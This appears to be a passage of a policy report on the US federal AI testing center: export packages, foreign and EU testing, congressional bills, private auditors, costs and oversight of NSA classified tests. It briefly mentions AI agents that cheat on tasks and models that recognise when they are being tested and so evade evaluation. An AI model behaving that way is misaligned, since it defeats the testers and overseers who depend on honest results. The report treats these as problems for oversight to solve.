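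2. The Commerce Department decides whether the package is in the national interest, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office.
3. American commercial diplomats offer the approved packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu".
4. The consortium may get diplomatic help, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders.

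The department received 78 applications by the June deadline. An official said this was three times the number expected, and officials warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for the work (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. Selection brings government support but no contract (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program. A second phase, opening on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

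The department calls the packages on its menu "vetted", but it vets them mainly for ownership and cybersecurity. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and companies controlled by a "country of concern" can't join a consortium. Each consortium must also state which cybersecurity standards its package meets, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The selection criteria include no test of how a model behaves and don't mention CAISI, although it belongs to the same department. The menu could therefore include a package with a model that no government tester has examined.

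There is little public evidence of what foreign buyers want. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told delegates at an Asia-Pacific meeting that he knew they wanted "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". These demands are mostly about control, such as where data is stored and whose law applies to it. A data center inside the country meets some of them, but the think tank IFP found that only 33 countries hosted any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. Meeting these demands does not require testing the model. IFP thinks some governments may also hesitate to adopt American AI without impartial evaluations. This prediction is plausible, but buyers have not been shown to say the same.

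IFP proposes a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", hardware and software that would let a buyer test American models on its own premises. Confidential computing, the approach behind secure enclaves, would let the buyer test a closed model without seeing its weights. The buyer could try to jailbreak the model, check whether it complies with local law and confirm that the tested version is the one it will use. CAISI would write the specification, so buyers would get American testing methods along with the models.

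IFP proposed this in December 2025, but the selection criteria published in April didn't include it. A buyer might also distrust a kit designed by the seller's government. Letting the buyer add its own questions would help if it has people who can write them and interpret the results.

### British tests and European law

A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia that wants an independent assessment of an American model will probably find more from the British government than from the US government, because CAISI's recent reports are about Chinese models, while UK AISI also reports on American ones.

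This need not hurt American companies. A good British test result may even help sell an American model, perhaps more than an American result would, because Britain has less of a stake in the sale. But Washington loses influence over what gets tested and what counts as a bad result. If the White House's review framework stopped developers from sharing unreleased models abroad, buyers would lose the early British assessments too.

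European rules are a stronger rival because they are law. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations and lets the European Commission demand access to a model to test it. No federal statute expressly gives an American agency that power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code of practice on how to meet the act's requirements, so European expectations already influence how American companies test.

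A larger CAISI wouldn't have prevented this, since Europe regulates for its own reasons. But one of the center's tasks is to resist burdensome foreign regulation, and American officials would argue more convincingly that a European test was unnecessary if they could offer a better one. They might also persuade Europe to accept American results, which would save developers from running similar tests twice.

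### The international network

The United States initially led international cooperation on testing. In November 2024, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it wanted to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

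In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the global network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The narrower focus may make cooperation easier, because governments can agree on how to calculate a margin of error even if they disagree about regulating AI.

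Britain's new role suggests that the United States has lost some influence in the network, but it doesn't show that a lack of capacity was the reason. UK AISI has more staff and money for such work, but the Trump administration may also not have wanted the role.

The network's publications, however, suggest that the US does have influence. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices and open questions on automated evaluations, and in July it completed its first best-practice document, aimed at third-party evaluators. The document covers how to choose a test's objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance, and run and record the tests. AISI says it builds on existing guidance, "most notably" NIST's AI 800-2, which NIST had published only in January, as a first draft. A small American team had therefore influenced ten members' shared advice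 within about six months, although it had no power to make them follow its guidance.

The three companion papers that AISI lists came from other members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, France's about priorities when resources are short, and Canada's about what evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except for details that would aid misuse or let developers train on the questions. If that becomes the international norm, the NSA's classified hacking benchmark will have little influence abroad, however good it is.

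The network plans to pay particular attention to AI agents next. CAISI has useful work to contribute on agents that cheat, but it also needs people to attend the meetings and negotiate the text. IFP estimates that a fully equipped center would spend $10.2 million a year on distributing its findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. Congress now gives CAISI about that much for all of its work.

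### Warnings about Chinese models

Users in other countries may also look to the US government for warnings about Chinese open-weight models. Those warnings need to come quickly, because users can build a model into their products within days of its release. CAISSI's first report on DeepSeek appeared eight months after R1's release. The center has since become much faster. CAISI, as it was then called, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI took seven days, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 took 34. With only a few dozen staff, it may not keep up that pace if several important models come out at once.

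The AI Action Plan ordered these reports, which have served policy as well as research. Foreign readers may therefore suspect a sales pitch, especially as the center is also supposed to help the United States dominate international standards.

The reports are more credible than that suggests. They include results favorable to Chinese developers, such as the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. Working with UK AISI on Kimi K3 probably helped too, because a second government endorsed the result.

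It is much less clear whether the warnings change what people use. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate that developers could get abilities similar to Opus 4.8's or GPT-5.5's from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the cost. Some buyers would accept weaker safeguards for that saving, or add their own filters. GLM-5.2 also came out within days of the American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. A foreign company could reasonably have worried more about losing access to an American model than about a Chinese model's safeguards.

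### Does testing cause leadership?

The main problem with the claim that weak testing weakens American leadership is the success of American companies. By IFP's figures, they made more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States as of 2025, and operated more than a quarter of those facilities. They also lead Europe's cloud market and its use of AI models. They achieved this while the federal testing center had about $10 million a year, so extensive government testing was evidently not necessary.

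Independent testing could still become more important. When American models were far ahead, buyers had little reason to ask for it before choosing one. Now that cheaper Chinese models trail by months, more buyers have a real choice, and evidence about security could sway some of them. Such evidence would matter most in what CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, calls "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American strategic interests would justify.

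Influence over standards may also be a result of American AI sales, not just a cause of them. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grids on American AI adopts American standards by default. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) similarly describes the United States as exporting security standards along with its technology. If they are right, the United States gains this influence whether or not its government tests anything. This is probably true of technical details, such as how applications connect to a model. It is less true of safety rules, since Europe uses American models heavily but still wrote its own AI law.

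Better evidence would have to separate the effect of testing from the effects of price, quality and politics:

- **Sales.** Foreign tenders might require an independent evaluation, or losing bidders might report that they lacked one. Researchers could also compare similar deals with and without an evaluation toolkit.
- **Trust.** A survey could show officials in several countries the same product description, with the tests credited at random to CAISSI, UK AISI or the developer, and ask whether they would buy it.
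- **Standards.** Researchers could trace how much of other countries' guidance comes from NIST's drafts, and whether foreign regulators accept CAISSI's results.
- **Warnings.** Downloads of a Chinese model could fall after a critical report, compared with those of similar models that CAISSI hadn't assessed.

The third kind of evidence already exists in one case, the network's use of AI 800-2. No public study appears to have established the other effects. IFP proposes tracking how quickly new data centers start operating, how heavily customers use them and whether customers renew their contracts. These are good measures of the export programme's success, but they wouldn't show whether testing contributed to it.

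The export programme is also too small for a precise experiment. If officials randomly gave a toolkit to 16 of the 33 consortia, and about half of each group won a contract, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 34 percentage points. The experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. Asking buyers why they chose one offer over another would be less rigorous but probably more informative.

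Foreign buyers may also distrust American technology for reasons unrelated to testing. Just Security describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on it because the United States has moved away from predictable export rules. The June order against Anthropic gave other countries a similar reason for distrust.

### Light rules and credible tests

The administration believes American companies stay ahead by building and selling quickly, so the government should promote exports and keep regulation light. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". On this view, wide adoption does more for American standards than a government test would.

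The concern about speed is reasonable. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier. If a government review delayed every American release by 30 days, that lead would shrink to about five months for customers. The delay would be worth it if the review caught serious flaws, but hard to justify if it mostly repeated the developer's own tests.

Supporters of more testing reply that buyers need reasons to trust a product as well as early access to it. IFP wants the export packages to include evaluation tools, and CNAS wants exports to rest on effective national security standards. Even the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme, calls for stronger security guarantees. These are meant to stop adversaries from gaining access to American technology or tampering with it, and wouldn't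 necessarily involve more tests of how models behave.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A test delays a release only if the developer has to wait for the result, and CAISI can also test models that are already on sale. Wanting light regulation is therefore a poor reason to keep the center small. A better reason for caution is that publishing a flaw in an American model will sometimes help a Chinese competitor win a contract. But foreign buyers have little reason to trust a government tester that reports only on rival countries' models.

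## What would close the gaps?

More money could close some of the gaps in federal testing within a year by paying for more test runs, outside specialists and trials with human participants. But it wouldn't require developers to share their logs or officials to look at test results, and it couldn't quickly produce a reliable test for models that can tell when they're being tested. Several proposals address these problems, but none had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

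The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) and the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would both write the center into law. The Great American AI Act, a broader House draft, would authorize $100 million a year and have the center license private auditors. In July its sponsors put the auditing rules into a separate House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the think tank IFP have each published a costed plan for a larger center. FAS has also published a plan for independent checks on the NSA's classified tests.

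| Proposal | What it would mainly repair | Cost per year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Legal footing, use of Energy Department laboratories | No sum for the center | In committee, no known action since February |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal footing, a voice in White House decisions | $20 million | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Money, pay, outside audits | $100 million plus fees | Discussion draft, partly introduced as separate bills |
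| FRONTIER Act | Auditors' access to companies, rules for emergency orders | No sum authorised | In committee since July |
| FAS's enlarged center | Secure computing, staff | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Proposal from 2025 |
| IFP's "equipped" center | Staff, range of testing | $84 million | Proposal from 2026 |
| Research centers as assessors | Outside check on the NSA | No estimate | Proposal from October |

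### Authorising money and providing it

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation act sets up the programme and names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriations act then provides the money, usually for one year. If Congress authorised $20 million for CAISSI but appropriated only $12 million, the center could spend $12 million. That money would be a small part of a large bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers about $81 billion of spending, so few members would have reason to fight over $20 million.

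The $20 million in the House bill comes from a procedural rule. According to Transformer, a bill may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million in this case. The rule presumably keeps other committees from promising money that the appropriators don't intend to provide.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources say instead that the rule stopped larger amounts before anyone formally introduced them. Both accounts could be true if Obernolte offered the amendment mainly to make a point.

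The ceiling matters less than it seems to, because Congress has funded the center since fiscal 2024 without any authorising law, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027, $27 million, is higher than the sum in the House bill. The annual spending bill is therefore the quicker way to get the center more money. However, that bill is also stalled, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled.

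### A place in law

The Commerce Department created CAISSI without a statute, so it could also close the center or change its tasks without one. Either bill would make that harder. Either would also rename the center, which the Senate bill would call the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House committee approved the bill, and FedScoop says the vote was unanimous. The bill's most useful clause would include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. When officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, no one had to consult the center. The clause would have given its director the right to take part, though the other participants could still have ignored the director's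 advice. The bill would also let the center make agreements for classified tests, including tests of nuclear risks.

The bill does less for publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation, but can't release any information from a developer without its consent. A company could argue that a score from a test of its unreleased model is such information. The center might then be free to report on Chinese models that anyone can download, while American developers could block reports on theirs. Congress could avoid this by stating that the center's own scores don't belong to the developer.

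The bill would also do little to protect the center's independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The White House could still remove a director after four days, as it did in April. Nothing in the bill would prevent the informal reporting to the White House that ABC News described. Giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time would help more than the statute's general wording.

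Talent is easier to legislate for, up to a point. The House bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president. In a center of 20 to 40 people, 15 well-paid experts could make a large difference, but a high salary won't attract people who expect to lose the job for political reasons.

S. 3952 is stronger on facilities. It would require NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testing programme within a year, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. This could give the center access to secure computers and weapons specialists that it would otherwise have to build or hire. But NIST would normally have to reimburse the laboratories, and the bill authorises no money for the center. The bill would also give the center 17 functions, including listing occupations that need AI training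 and studying how AI could help fight fraud. Such tasks would take the center's few dozen staff away from testing.

Two of the Senate bill's safeguards could backfire. One gives only the developer and NIST access to the developer's confidential material, which could keep the laboratories from seeing what they are supposed to help test. The other requires the commerce secretary to ensure "no duplication" with the work of the Energy Department's research bodies and "relevant industries". Read literally, it might stop the center from repeating a developer's tests, although independent testing requires some duplication.

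Neither bill gives the center a right of access, so developers would keep their main source of influence over it. The House bill would give them another by requiring the director to consult AI developers, but not independent testers, before publishing any standard or guideline.

### Private auditors

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would take a different approach to access, requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says CAISSI would license the auditors, charge them and large developers fees, and pay its own experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows.

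The draft satisfied few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry objected to the audits and to sharing data. According to Transformer, the plan to override state laws on AI development lost the draft most Democrats' support and left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

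The FRONTIER Act keeps the auditors but narrows the override to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the larger framework. Its strictest rules apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. For them, the system would work like this:

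1. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security writes the rules and licenses auditors that can show a sound plan and independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the auditor reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will fix, and the auditor has a week to judge whether that is enough.
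5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

This would do much to close the access gap, because a developer that refused access could face fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also produce public information about American models whether or not the White House was willing to publish it.

The developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The bill has rules against conflicts of interest, but the market would be tiny. If six developers qualified and three auditors competed for them, each auditor would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work. That gives each auditor a strong reason to please its clients. The advocacy group Fathom replies that the government can revoke an auditor's licence if its work fails in practice. That threat is useful, but revoking a licence after a catastrophe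 would be too late. The bill also protects auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless someone died or was seriously injured and wilful misconduct can be shown.

A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and let a neutral body assign the auditors. FAS has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would instead report every year on whether the auditors are independent. These reports would help Congress correct the system later.

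Auditors would face the same scientific problems as the government. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing so fast, but the remaining standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of that catastrophe is below 1% a year. Nobody can yet tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

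The government would need its own testers to check the auditors. The bill lets the under secretary see the full reports and order another assessment to reproduce a finding, but a licensed auditor would also do that assessment. The bill's section on auditors doesn't give government scientists access to the model itself.

### Could NIST stay neutral?

Developers share unreleased models with NIST partly because it can't punish them. If CAISSI tested models by invitation and also licensed the auditors whose reports could lead to fines, developers would have a reason to share less. The Great American AI Act partly addresses this by moving the center out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act instead denies the center any regulatory power and bars governments from using what developers share to regulate them.

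The FRONTIER Act gives regulation to the new under secretary, which looks like the best of the three arrangements. CAISSI could continue as a scientific adviser while the under secretary enforced the rules. But the bill authorises no money for the under secretary's office, and its fees on developers are meant to cover only the costs of a register. An office without its own specialists would probably borrow CAISSI's, and companies might then stop seeing the center as neutral.

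The bill also addresses the procedural failure of June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model provisionally, but would otherwise need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk first. If the secretary had published relevant test methods, the finding would need a technical assessment that applied them. Officials couldn't use another law to restrict a model on the same grounds. The bill leaves two loopholes. A secretary who published no methods would need no technical assessment, and officials could still restrict a model for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

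LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. This Congress ends in weeks, so the bill's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it next year.

### What a larger center would cost

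FAS's plan concentrates on secure computing. The center would need 80 to 150 technical staff. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, they would cost roughly $28 million to $53 million a year, out of a total annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Much of the rest would presumably go to computing, security and support. FAS would assign 40–60% of all staff to technical research, 25–35% to security work such as attacking models, 10–15% to policy and 15–20% to support.

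The chips account for little of the setup cost. If the center bought 512 at $40,000 each, it would spend about $20 million on them, out of a total of at least $155 million. Most of the rest would have to cover things like a building and the equipment to protect it from a hostile state's spies. FAS expected construction to begin only 12 to 18 months into its plan, so money for this facility wouldn't improve testing within a year.

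IFP's $84 million plan emphasizes the range of work more. It includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working on international standards, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining amount, about $32 million, would pay for support staff, computing, contractors and overhead. IFP also describes a $26 million version that could run basic tests but would have to drop many secondary tasks. The administration's 2027 request is close to $26 million.

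IFP may have underestimated the cost of developing tests. It assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the center could later move the engineers to other work. That may hold for the software that runs the tests but is much less likely to hold for the questions, since several benchmarks have become too easy for leading models within a year or two.

Some of IFP's ideas for funding CAISI don't need Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP considers roughly 70% of it flexible. Moving $16 million to CAISI would take about 2% of that flexible money, but it would come from other laboratories that already face cuts. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations.

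IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to raise private money for NIST. A foundation could pay for fellowships more flexibly than the government can. But if AI companies were among its main donors, the center would depend on them for money as well as access. Congress could reduce this risk by barring donations from companies whose models the center tests.

### Outside assessors for the classified tests

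The NSA both sets and applies the hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed bringing in federally funded research and development centers, private organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The four candidates it names are a MITRE security center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under the proposal, one of them would assess a model before federal officials made the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models.

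Using the four centers is probably the fastest way to get a second opinion on classified tests, because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Their outside work is also limited, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and are more independent of the industry than a private auditor would be.

These centers are less independent of the government. The Pentagon would choose the assessor, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NSA also sponsors the computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking its own sponsor. A center sponsored mainly by another agency would be a better choice.

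An extra assessment would also take time, but an assessor could limit the delay by working alongside the NSA and repeating only a random sample of its tests. Publishing how often their results agreed would give outsiders some evidence about how reliable the benchmark is without revealing any of its tasks.

### Should the center move?

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISSI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, Transformer reports. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which may conflict with finding faults in American products. The House bill would allow a study only if the commerce secretary wanted one, and only of a move within the department.

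The Energy Department is the strongest candidate because it has classified computers and weapons specialists. The Pentagon could connect tests more closely to military needs. The State Department has diplomatic expertise but would add little to the testing.

But each of the two stronger candidates has a conflict of interest. The Energy Department promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. The Pentagon buys frontier models and is in court with one of their developers. The NSA might want to use a model's hacking skills rather than publicise them. A security agency would probably also publish less and find it harder to work with foreign partners. Moving the center would also separate it from NIST's standards work and could mean renegotiating agreements with five developers. Leaving the center at NIST and paying for regular access to the Energy Department's laboratories would bring most of the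 benefits with much less disruption.

### What could change within a year

Even $5 million more would make a noticeable difference. At the prices used earlier for CAISI's work, it could pay for long agent tests of ten models ($2 million), one uplift trial with 240 people ($1.2 million) and four specialists on contract for a year ($1.8 million). Hiring permanent staff would take longer, since NIST has been slow to fill AI posts it already has the money for.

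| Gap | Main remedy | Could it close within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test runs | Money for computing | Yes |
| No published uplift trial | Money and specialists | Probably, for one or two risks |
| Too few chemists and biologists | Contracts and borrowed laboratory staff | Partly |
| No secure computers of its own | Money and construction | No, but it could borrow some |
| No right to see logs, reasoning or weights | A law | Unlikely, unless developers agree |
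| No duty to consult testers before restricting a model | A law or an executive order | Yes, by executive order |
| Officials can block reports | A law | Unlikely |
| Models that recognise tests | Better science | No |
| No agreed limit on dangerous help | Better science and a political decision | No |

Money would help with the last two gaps only slowly, because it would fund experiments and nobody can predict when those will produce results. A legal right to study the internal workings of closed models would also help researchers deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

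The president could make some changes without Congress. An amended order could require the NSA to consult CAISSI about each model, require officials to produce a written technical finding within a week of restricting a model, and let CAISSI publish summary scores. The Commerce Department could also appoint a permanent director. These steps would cost almost nothing, but the White House would have to limit its own discretion, and any later president could cancel the order.
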